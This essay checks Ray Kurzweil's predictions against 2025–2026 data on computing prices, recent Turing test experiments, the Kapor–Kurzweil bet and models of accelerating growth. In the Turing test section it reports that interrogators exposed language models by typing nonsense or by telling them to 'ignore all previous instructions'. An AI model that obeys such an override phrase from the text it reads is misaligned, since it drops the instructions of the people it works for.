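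Kurzweil's own version of the claim requires one year's new computers to provide 10²⁶ cps by the early 2030s, and recent growth would come close to meeting it. The AI chips sold in 2025 provided about 2.6 × 10²² cps, counted in 8-bit operations. Yearly production would have to grow 2.8-fold every year from 2025 to reach 10²⁶ in 2033. At the recent rate of 2.5-fold, it would get there in 2034, one year late. Phones, laptops and gaming cards, which Epoch AI leaves out, could make up part of the difference.

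The forecast is doing well, but through a different mix of causes from the one he described. In his calculation, spending stays at $1 trillion a year after 2030 and only the price of computing changes. Investment in AI hardware and buildings alone has nearly reached that sum four years early, and the projection to 2034 assumes that it will continue to rise steeply. (The appendix to his book puts the resources for computing at about $1 trillion a year already in 2005, ten times the figure for that year in his main calculation.) A crossing in 2034 that cost tens of trillions of dollars a year would literally fulfil his forecast but give much weaker support to the price curve behind it.

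### Brains and chips have no common unit

A sceptic can object that brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so comparing them with chips in operations per second may be meaningless. The result certainly depends on the kind of operation. If all 8.3 billion people did sums in their heads and each finished one every ten seconds, together they would do 830 million sums per second, fewer than a single personal computer could do in 2005. By this measure one desktop computer overtook the human race long ago, but nobody thinks this is the crossing Kurzweil meant.

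Carlsmith avoids this problem by comparing computers and brains by the tasks they can do, which requires no shared unit. He estimates how many operations per second would be enough for a computer to do what a brain does. His estimates don't depend on the brain itself performing anything like those operations, and he denies that any single figure is uniquely "equivalent" to a brain. On this approach, the crossing is the point at which the world's machines could do the work of all human brains if they had suitable programs.

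A drawback of this solution is that the threshold depends on software. A more efficient program does the same work with fewer operations, so programmers could bring the crossing forward without new chips. A computer also has to store information and move it quickly. Carlsmith sets these requirements aside by assuming that the machine has enough memory and bandwidth to use its full speed, which real machines often lack.

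The common unit is only approximate, even for comparing chips. Epoch AI cautions that an H100-equivalent of one company's chips may be more or less useful than an H100-equivalent of another's, because the chips differ in memory, bandwidth and software stability. In November 2026 it published an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. Anyone who prefers the new index would expect a crossing sooner, but would also need a figure for the human brain on the same scale, and none exists.

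The objection shows that the date at which computers overtake brains depends on the convention used to compare them. The claim is still testable, because a forecaster can specify beforehand how many operations equal one brain, how long the numbers are, and whether to count all machines or only new ones. Kurzweil specified 10¹⁶ cps and one year's production, but not the length of the numbers. If the convention were chosen afterwards, a defender who assumed yearly tripling could pick a brain estimate from the table to put the crossing in almost any year from 2026 to 2043, and a critic could postpone it just as easily.

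### How much a crossing would support the thesis

Even if the crossing arrives on time by Kurzweil's convention, it would be weak evidence for his wider thesis, because any quantity that grows exponentially for long enough overtakes any fixed level. If the world's computing power grew by only 5% a year, it would still match all human brains at 10¹⁵ each in about 109 years. Someone who thinks computers will never be intelligent could use the same sales figures to predict the same crossing in the same year. In Popper's terms, the crossing is therefore a mild test of the thesis as a whole.

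Passing the combined capacity of all human brains also changes nothing in the machines. If the world had half as many people, computers would pass that mark seven or eight months earlier at the tripling rate, without any change in what each computer can do. The number of people alive matters to the calculation only because Kurzweil chose humanity as his yardstick.

A missed crossing would be more informative, because it would contradict a figure that Kurzweil derived from his theory. Computers might have stopped getting cheaper as fast as he expected, or companies might have stopped buying as many. Only the first would count against the trend claim, and researchers can already use price records to tell the two apart.

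## The price of computing against Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil published a formula for the computing power that $1,000 buys in any given year, so anyone can check the trend against actual prices. Computing has kept getting cheaper at a fairly steady exponential rate, but not at the accelerating rate the formula predicts. Without that acceleration, $1,000 of computing will match all human brains in the 2070s or later instead of the mid-2040s.

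### The formula

The same formula appears in Kurzweil's 2001 essay and in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*:

log₁₀ (cps per $1,000) = 6.00 × (20.40 / 6.00)^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11.00

For 1900 the exponent is zero, so the result is 6.00 − 11.00 = −5, meaning $1,000 bought 10⁻⁵ calculations per second, or about one a day. For 2000 the result is 20.40 − 11.00 = 9.4, meaning $1,000 bought 10⁹·⁴, or about 2.5 billion, calculations per second.

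In ordinary exponential growth, the logarithm rises by the same amount every year. In Kurzweil's formula, it rises by slightly more each year, because the first term grows by a factor of 3.4 every century, or about 1.2% a year. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. According to the formula, computing power per dollar grows by about 85% a year in 2005, 115% in 2023 and 170% in 2045.

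| Year | Computing power for $1,000, by the formula | Doubling time in that year | Kurzweil's milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10^10.7 cps | 14 months | |
| 2023 | 10^16.0 cps | 11 months | One human brain for $1,000 |
| 2026 | 10^17.0 cps | 11 months | |
| 2037 | 10^21.1 cps | 9 months | One human brain for one cent |
| 2045 | 10^24.4 cps | 8 months | |
| 2049 | 10^26.2 cps | 8 months | All human brains for $1,000 |

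In the main argument of his 2005 book, Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s, several years later than his formula implies, and 10²⁶ cps by the mid-2040s, about four years earlier than it implies. The formula's value for 2045 is about a fortieth of what that argument requires, so the formula doesn't quite support his date of 2045, even if computer prices follow it perfectly.

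He derives the double exponential from a simple model. Let *V* be computing power per dollar, *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *N* the money spent on computing, with *c*₁ and *c*₂ as constants. More knowledge makes computers better, and more computing produces knowledge faster:

*V* = *c*₁*W*  and  d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = (*c*₁*c*₂*N*) × *W*, so knowledge and computing power per dollar both grow at the rate *c*₁*c*₂*N*. Growth is exponential if spending (*N*) stays level, and the growth rate itself rises exponentially if spending does.

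### Kurzweil's later figures

In his 2024 book, whose price chart ends in 2023, Kurzweil reported an 11,200-fold gain since 2005. The formula predicts a gain of about 220,000-fold over that period, about twenty times as much, and had predicted an 11,200-fold gain by 2019. The doubling time, which Kurzweil had put at one year in 2005, averaged sixteen months instead of falling.

Part of the 11,200-fold gain comes from the adjustment for inflation. US consumer prices rose by a little more than half between 2005 and 2023. In unadjusted dollars, the gain would be about 7,200-fold, with a doubling time of seventeen months.

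Kurzweil's absolute figures are further from the formula. In Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), a radio interview, he gave the latest value on his chart as 135 billion cps per dollar. That is 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, about eighty times below the formula's value for 2023. If the formula's $1,000 is in dollars from about the year 2000, it equals roughly $1,800 in 2023, and the gap narrows to a factor of 45. In a TED talk the same year, transcribed by The Singju Post, he credited a new Nvidia chip with half a trillion cps per dollar. That is 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, about 45 times below the formula's value of 2.3 × 10¹⁶ for 2024.

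Kurzweil's 2001 essay says that its figures from 2000 onwards assume neural network calculations, which specialised hardware can do at least a hundred times more cheaply than an ordinary processor. A defender could use this caveat to explain the whole gap if the 2023 figure came from an ordinary processor. But AI chips are built for these calculations, so current figures already include the benefit. If the figure of 11,200 compares an ordinary computer of 2005 with a specialised chip of 2023, it may even overstate the underlying growth.

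Kurzweil also changed his description of the curve. In 2001 he wrote that his 49 machines formed "another exponential curve" on a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth would form a straight line. In the Science Friday interview he called the line "absolutely straight" and said that computing had advanced by the same step every year, whatever the technology. The two descriptions conflict, and his later figures fit the straight line better. They imply an average doubling time of about nineteen months from 1939 to 2005 and sixteen months from 2005 to 2023. That is a slight acceleration, whereas in the formula the doubling time falls from two and a half years in 1939 to eleven months in 2023.

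Kurzweil developed his formula during exceptionally good years for computing. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an online essay, defends the upward-bending curve, and a former chip designer replied to it with a list of record prices. On that list, a hundredfold gain took six years from 1997, the next took nine, and the one after that, ending in 2023, took eleven, so the doubling time lengthened from about eleven months to sixteen and then twenty. A doubling time of one year was a fair description of 2001, but Kurzweil was wrong to expect it to keep shrinking.

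The essay makes a prediction that people can check by 2030. It says the bending curve implies roughly a thousandfold improvement in seven years, while steady exponential growth implies roughly tenfold. By the end of 2025, the gain should have been about fifteenfold on the first path and about 2.5-fold on the second.

### Independent measurements

The newest independent measurement agrees with the slower path. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them, in constant dollars. It multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so that a switch to shorter number formats would not count as progress. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5, from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second.

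The fitted trend is 49% a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 2.3 years. The formula's doubling time of eleven months is well outside this interval. But the record covers only three years, and growth was uneven. It was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The later months alone would suggest a return to Kurzweil's one-year doubling time.

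At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought an average of about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit operations per second. The formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ for 2025, almost 300 times as much. Kurzweil's chart shows the best machines rather than the average, so Google's TPU v6e chip is a fairer comparison. It provides about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000, and the formula's figure is still about 110 times as high. Epoch AI prices the chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which is probably less than an outside buyer would pay.

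These sales figures also contradict Kurzweil's model of why growth accelerates, in which the growth rate is proportional to spending. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose about sixteenfold, from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, but the rate at which their price-performance improved rose nowhere near sixteenfold. Kurzweil called the model a first-order analysis, and AI chips are only part of the world's spending on computing. Still, within AI hardware, the link between spending and growth is far weaker than he assumed.

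Longer records span more of the period since his 2005 book. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 of Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. GPUs, or graphics processing units, carry out many calculations in parallel, and most AI runs on them. The chips' speed on 16-bit numbers rose by 62% a year, but launch prices rose by 15% a year, so speed per dollar rose by 41% a year before adjusting for inflation.

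Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computing on central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, fell more slowly after 2005 and slowed again after 2015. GPUs continued to get cheaper, but also more slowly after 2015. The table converts these results into doubling times and adds an earlier study by Epoch AI and one by AI Impacts.

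| Series | Period | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| Best machines, from Kurzweil's figures | 2005–2023 | 1.3 years |
| AI chips sold, Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit, Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 2.0 years |
| The same GPUs, 32-bit, Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 2.5 years |
| GPUs of all kinds, Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
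| GPUs, Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | 3.7 years |
| Best price-performance, AI Impacts | Up to early 2017 | 3.7 years |
| CPUs, Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | Over 20 years |

Much of the disagreement comes from tensor cores, circuits that Nvidia introduced in 2017 to speed up the matrix multiplications used in AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues include them as soon as they become available. They report that some studies that treat tensor cores separately find growth rates for 16-bit speed 26 to 37 percentage points lower. Including them seems right for Kurzweil's claim, since he asks how many calculations $1,000 buys by any means.

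All these series measure calculation alone. Over the same eighteen years, Nvidia's chips gained only 9% a year in memory capacity per dollar and 8% in the speed at which data moves to and from memory. A program that spends most of its time fetching data has benefited much less from cheaper computing than the table suggests.

AI is getting cheaper much faster than chips are. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks falls by a factor of five to ten each year. This is faster than even Kurzweil's formula predicts, but it cannot count as a success for the formula, which is about calculations per dollar. Better software can lower the price of a benchmark score without any change in the hardware.

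### What steady growth does to the dates

The records refute the double exponential. Under it, the doubling time should have fallen to eleven months by 2023, but every series in the table puts it above a year. The weaker claim that computing gets exponentially cheaper has done much better. A doubling time that lengthened over a whole decade would count against this claim too, and CPUs alone clearly fail that test. For the best hardware of any kind, the doubling time lengthened considerably after the boom around 2000 but has stayed near twenty months since about 2012. This is close to the 1939 to 2005 average, so it looks more like a return to the normal pace than the end of the trend.

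Without the acceleration, the second of Kurzweil's two main dates slips far more than the first. If the computing that $1,000 buys doubles every sixteen months from his 2023 figure, it will reach 10¹⁷ cps in about 2036, a few years after his date of the early 2030s, and 10²⁶ cps in about 2076, some thirty years after his date of the mid-2040s. Using Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years and starting from the best chip of 2025 gives about 2039 and 2090. At the sixteen-month pace, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁹ cps in 2045, several million times less than the main argument requires.

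### One brain for $1,000

Kurzweil's most concrete forecast about prices was that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain, and its date has passed. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* gave 2019. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge in the early 2000s, he expected it in about twenty years. His 2001 essay gives around 2020 in the text and around 2023 in the list of results from the formula. He put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second until his 2005 book, where he lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶.

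His 2023 figure, counted back at sixteen months per doubling, implies that $1,000 bought about 2 × 10¹³ cps in 2019, a thousandth of the brain's capacity in the 1999 forecast. For 2023, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* lists several chips that provided between 5 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000. A reply to the essay notes that the tensor cores in Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card then priced at about $1,600, can do 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That gives 4 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, one twenty-fifth of the brain's capacity by the 2005 figure. These prices cover only the card or chip, so a complete computer provided less per $1,000.

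By Kurzweil's own estimate of the brain's computing power, the forecast failed. At the recent pace it will come true between about 2031 and 2036, roughly a decade late. It had already come true by 2019 if the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, the lowest of the independent estimates, but not by 2023 if the figure is 10¹⁵. A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by about three years on Kurzweil's curve in the 2020s and by almost six at Epoch AI's rate.

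In the Science Friday interview, Kurzweil said that matching human abilities would take about a trillion calculations per second, which he expected in 2029. He seems to have meant a trillion per dollar, or 10¹⁵ for $1,000, which is a tenth of the requirement he gave in 2005.

### One technology after another

Kurzweil expects the trend to outlast any single technology, because a new one takes over when the old one's S-curve levels off. He lists five technologies so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he predicted that by 2019 at the latest engineers would be unable to shrink transistors further, and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would come next.

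A limit arrived in the mid-2000s, though not quite the one Kurzweil expected. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so engineers could fit more of them on a chip and run them faster without overheating it. When this relationship, known as Dennard scaling, broke down, processor clock speeds stalled. Kurzweil's account predicts both the levelling-off in Coyle and Hampton's figures for CPUs and the later shift of much of the work to GPUs. He also expected the next technology to be massively parallel, as GPUs are. But GPUs are mostly flat chips made of silicon transistors, so by his list they belong to the fifth technology, which the sixth has not yet replaced.

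This flexibility makes the succession hard to test, because people can always find a successor by calling some successful product a new technology after the fact. A better test uses only the prices. According to a later talk quoted on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, nobody looking at the price chart can see where one type of hardware ends and the next begins. A long flat stretch between technologies would contradict that claim, whatever the hardware was called.

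How long and how flat a plateau must be to count against Kurzweil's curve is a matter of judgement. At sixteen months per doubling, price-performance improves about 180-fold in a decade. A reasonable threshold would be a decade in which the best hardware of any kind improves less than tenfold, a doubling time of more than three years, measured in constant dollars and with numbers of the same bit length. CPUs alone were well below this pace from 2015 to 2022, but the best AI hardware was not.

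In 2026 a shortage of memory chips reversed the trend for some buyers. Early in the year, Kundu reported in *The memory shortage is driving up prices* that some graphics cards cost 25% to 50% more than their list prices. According to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, Nvidia's RTX 5090 now sells for about $4,920, up from $1,999 at its launch in January 2025. A buyer of this card gets 59% less computing power per dollar than at launch, which cancels more than two years of progress at Epoch AI's rate. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, so it excludes the shortage. Shop prices for gaming cards also may not reflect what data centres pay.

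The shortage is caused by demand from AI data centres, which will use roughly 70% of the world's main type of memory chip this year, not by a physical limit on computing. But the trend claim is about prices, so a shortage counts against it if it lasts long enough, and some in the industry expect this one to continue into the 2030s. If $1,000 bought no more computing power in January 2030 than it does at today's RTX 5090 price, price-performance would have to double about every thirteen months over the following five years to reach ten times its January 2025 level by January 2035.

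## Whether human-level intelligence comes with the computing power

Computers with roughly the power of a human brain have existed for many years. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that supercomputers had almost enough computing power to emulate a brain, and five H100 chips now reach his figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Yet for well over a decade after the book, no machine, however fast, came near human intelligence. That would have refuted his claim about intelligence if he had said that computing power alone was enough. But he also requires the right software, so testing his claim depends on where he thought the software would come from, and when.

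### Software from the brain

Kurzweil's plan for the software starts with better brain scanners. He expected that in the 2020s billions of nanobots, or microscopic robots, would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its activity. Researchers would use the recordings to build working models of one brain region after another, until they understood how human intelligence operates. Engineers would then combine its principles with methods from other AI research and add machines' existing strengths in storing and sharing information.

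Kurzweil thought this was manageable because whole brain regions are often simpler to describe than the neurons in them. The human genome, which has to contain the plan for growing a brain, also compresses to between 30 million and 100 million bytes, about the size of an average computer program of the time. Some of his colleagues thought it would take a century or more to understand the brain in detail. Kurzweil answered that they were assuming progress would continue at its current pace, while the tools were improving exponentially.

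Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this in a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs the argument, there are only three ways to get the software, and none of them was likely to work by 2045:

- Scientists could come to understand the brain in detail. But brain science advances irregularly, through occasional discoveries such as the brain's ability to rewire itself, and each new level of understanding reveals a more complicated level below it.
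- Engineers could duplicate a brain. But even with a good scan, they would need to know how the parts behave, and they know little about that.
- AI researchers could build something equivalent from scratch. But AI seemed a long way from this, and Allen and Greaves saw no exponential progress there either.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that they had confused the brain's detail with its design. He argued that simulating a pancreas does not require simulating everything inside each of its cells.

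Others thought Allen and Greaves overstated how much understanding is needed. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. On this point, Kurzweil is closer to his critics than to Cannon. He grants in the 2005 book that someone could in theory copy a brain without knowing its overall plan, but thinks this is unlikely to work in practice because people have to understand the brain to know which details matter.

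AI Impacts considered the dispute open because Allen's article gives no measure of how fast either field was moving. Fifteen years later, each side looks partly wrong. Kurzweil's nanobot scanners do not exist, and nobody has built a working simulation of a whole human brain, so Allen and Greaves had good reason to doubt that brain science would supply the software on his schedule. But they also dismissed AI research, which produced the progress. Today's most capable systems are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, and their developers built them without a detailed model of any brain.

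### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) set the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. To pass, a computer would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (KurzweilAI, 2002), Kapor doubted that anything without a body and a human life to draw on could do so.

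Turing said little about how long his test should last or who should judge it. The rules of the bet, in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are much more specific. Each man appoints one member of a committee, and the two members choose a neutral third. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", people unknown to the judges who compete against the computer. Every judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. The candidates may invent their life stories. Afterwards each judge labels every candidate as human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. The computer passes if it meets two conditions:

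- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

Even a computer that imitates a human perfectly could fail the ranking condition in a trial by chance. If the judges can't tell the computer from the foils and rank the four at random, without ties, it will finish in the top two only half the time. Ties raise its chances somewhat. A session includes at least three trials, but the published rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. The committee will have to decide this, preferably before anyone sees the results.

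The bet is still open in December 2026. Kurzweil can call for a session before the final one in 2029, but he would have to raise the money for it. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, 524 forecasters put the chance that an AI will pass under these rules in time at 85%. That figure is at least a year old.

Kurzweil has already passed up one chance to say that his prediction had come true. In 2014 the organisers of a competition announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking, published a transcript of a conversation with it, and predicted a long period of dubious claims about passing the test.

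### What recent Turing tests found

Language models have since passed much more careful tests. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 students and 158 online workers. In each round, an interrogator messaged a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which one was the person. If interrogators can't tell the two apart, they should choose the machine about half the time.

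Some of the language models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They analysed 1,023 of these games, and then 396 more with 205 new participants, each lasting fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place.

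| Machine | Judged to be the human in 5-minute games | In 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the real people did. Without it, the same model, with the same knowledge and reasoning ability, lost nearly two-thirds of its games, so the test evidently depends a great deal on manner. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the games and made small talk far more often. When they judged a witness human because it didn't know something, they were usually right, so to pass, a machine has to hide much of its knowledge. Jones and Bergen suggest that the Turing test measures how humanlike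 a machine is, and intelligence only indirectly.

Questions about human experiences, which Kapor expected to expose a machine, were among the least effective in their study. Models are trained on so much writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face that they can easily imitate people who have experienced it. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions.

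A test in Finnish gave a similar result. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games. Judges ended up right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The researchers had expected a smaller language and its culture to make imitation harder.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could and set no time limit. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. In another 37 games a man pretended to be a woman, which was Turing's own standard of comparison, and interrogators identified the players correctly only 16 times. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier passes. But their games against the computer averaged only fourteen minutes, shorter than the fifteen-minute games in which GPT-5 passed, and they found no significant effect of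 duration on accuracy. The model and its instructions seem a better explanation. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and the researchers told it to answer in formal language, almost the reverse of the persona that worked for GPT-4.5.

### Why these passes do not settle the bet

The two-hour interviews in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet are eight times as long as the longest that a language model has passed in these experiments. Conversations in the fifteen-minute games had a median of 22 messages, so an interview at the same pace would have about 176, giving a model many more chances to contradict itself. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an earlier version of their study, Jones and Bergen (2025) list the bet's rules among the variants that differ from the test they ran. They also say that tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges, have yet to be tried.

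The choice of judges may matter as much as the length. Students and online workers mostly chatted about their day, whereas the committee can appoint people who know how language models fail. Conversations with a machine do differ from those between humans in ways such judges could look for. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) had various programs read 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games and pick which conversation in each pair was between two humans. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, was right 89% of the time and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, while the people who had conducted the interviews were right only 55% of the time. The best detectors are newer than the models they examined and may have seen similar text in training, so they might do worse against current models.

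The bet's rules exclude anyone who relies on machine intelligence, even on an external computer, so judges may not use a detector and will have to notice the same signs unaided. More time might help them, though Hager and colleagues found no simple link between conversation length and the accuracy of human or machine judges.

The outcome of the bet also might not show whether machines have reached human-level intelligence. A machine might reason better than every judge and still lose because it writes a little too smoothly. If no computer passes by the end of 2029, Kurzweil will have missed his most precise deadline, but to judge the claim about intelligence, people will also have to look at what machines can do when they are not imitating humans.

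### What machines can do in late 2026

In some fields, AI now does intellectual work that no human had managed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard optimisation problems. The release included a formal version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by a LessWrong writer called djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

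Ordinary office work has been harder in some respects. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor.

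Google researchers looked for models' weaknesses using 544 questions that people find easy, which they developed from questions that some model had got wrong (Kelly and colleagues, *Humanity's First Exam*, November 2026). The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of these correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers.

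Whether this amounts to human-level intelligence depends on the standard. A machine that settles famous conjectures is far better at mathematics than nearly everyone, but an employer also wants someone who can judge which results matter and who doesn't fail when a question changes slightly. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. He puts the chance of such a system before 2028 at more than half, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). If one arrives by then, Kurzweil's date of 2029 will have been slightly too late.

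### A correct date and a wrong route

The rules of the bet define a computer so broadly that any nonbiological technology qualifies, so Kurzweil can win with a machine built without brain scans. But how the machine is built matters for his theory. In his 2005 book, he wrote that a functional simulation of human intelligence would pass the Turing test by 2029, and that this would confirm researchers' understanding of how the brain works. If a language model passes in 2029, it will not confirm that understanding. Kurzweil has kept the 2029 date, but in the introduction to his 2024 book he credits AI's breakthroughs to new algorithms and the availability of large amounts of data.

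Computing power has also played a smaller direct role than the Singularity thesis suggests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the recent growth in what models can do has come mostly from better algorithms. By Kaplan's account, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that were ahead of all earlier models. Kurzweil estimates that all human brains together perform 10²⁶ calculations per second. By that estimate, training each of these models took less computing than humanity's brains do in one second.

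The comparison is very different for a single brain. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁶ operations per second will perform about 10²⁵ by the age of thirty. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is about ten times that. The capacity of one brain may therefore be a rough guide to how much computing a capable machine needs, but the combined capacity of all brains is not. Kurzweil expects computers to overtake that combined capacity in the 2030s, but this may have little to do with when machines become intelligent.

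If a computer passes the test in 2029, Kurzweil's forecast will have come true, but a forecast can come true without supporting the theory behind it. Suppose a planner predicts that a town will reach 100,000 people by 2030 because of a new car factory, and it does so because a university opens instead. The planner was right about the population but has learned nothing about the effect of car factories. Kurzweil's date depended on cheap hardware by around 2020 and on software from the brain about ten years later. The hardware is running late, and the software did not come from studying the brain. If the date proves right, it will be partly because companies were willing to spend far more than $1,000 on a machine, and partly because nobody had to wait for brain scans.

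A defender can reply that reverse-engineering was never the core of the theory. On this broader reading, exponentially cheaper computing will make some route to intelligent software work, and it hardly matters which. This view has considerable support. A personal computer of 2005 would have needed about three billion years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so nobody could have trained today's models on that era's hardware at any reasonable cost. Kaplan, too, calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But the broader reading rules out much less than the original, and it gives no basis for predicting 2029 or any other year.

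A machine passing the test by 2029 would still be strong evidence against the views of some of Kurzweil's opponents. Allen and Greaves considered that researchers might build human-level AI from scratch, and still thought it unlikely by 2045. A pass would be weaker evidence for Kurzweil over others who also expected early success. Vinge's 1993 forecast named a similar period but left open how the intelligence would arise. If a language model passes the test, the result will support Vinge's vaguer theory more than Kurzweil's detailed one.

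If computing stopped getting cheaper for years, the effect on AI would help to show how much its progress depends on cheap hardware. If AI kept improving at the same pace for years while $1,000 bought no more computing and companies spent no more on it, better algorithms would be enough to explain the progress. If AI slowed soon after prices stopped falling, the link Kurzweil drew between cheaper computing and machine intelligence would look much stronger, even though he was wrong about the brain scans.

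## Tests for self-accelerating growth

Fast growth alone would not make AI a sudden break with all earlier history. Computers could get cheaper by the same percentage every year for a century without causing such a break. The usual argument for one is that better machines speed up the work of building still better ones. If so, progress should take less and less time to double, and people can look for this in existing records. In 2026 at least one leading AI company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the records do not yet show that such a speed-up continues. Most of the economic tests have found no acceleration.

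### Growth that reaches infinity

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil also considers other ways in which *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, could feed its own growth. One general form is

d*W*/d*t* = *W*ᵃ

The left side is the knowledge added per unit of time, and the exponent *a* sets how strongly existing knowledge speeds up further additions. When *a* is 1, the rate is proportional to existing knowledge, so growth is exponential. When *a* is above 1, *W* becomes infinite at a finite time.

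If *a* = 2 and *W* starts at 1, the solution is *W* = 1/(1 − *t*), which reaches 2 at *t* = 0.5, 4 at 0.75 and 8 at 0.875. The first doubling takes 0.5 time units and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit in before *t* = 1.

For other exponents, each doubling takes 2^(1 − *a*) times as long as the one before. With *a* = 1.1, this factor is 0.93, and *W* has to grow about a thousandfold before the doubling time halves. Growth with an exponent barely above 1 also reaches infinity in a finite time, but an observer with imperfect data could easily mistake it for steady exponential growth for a long time.

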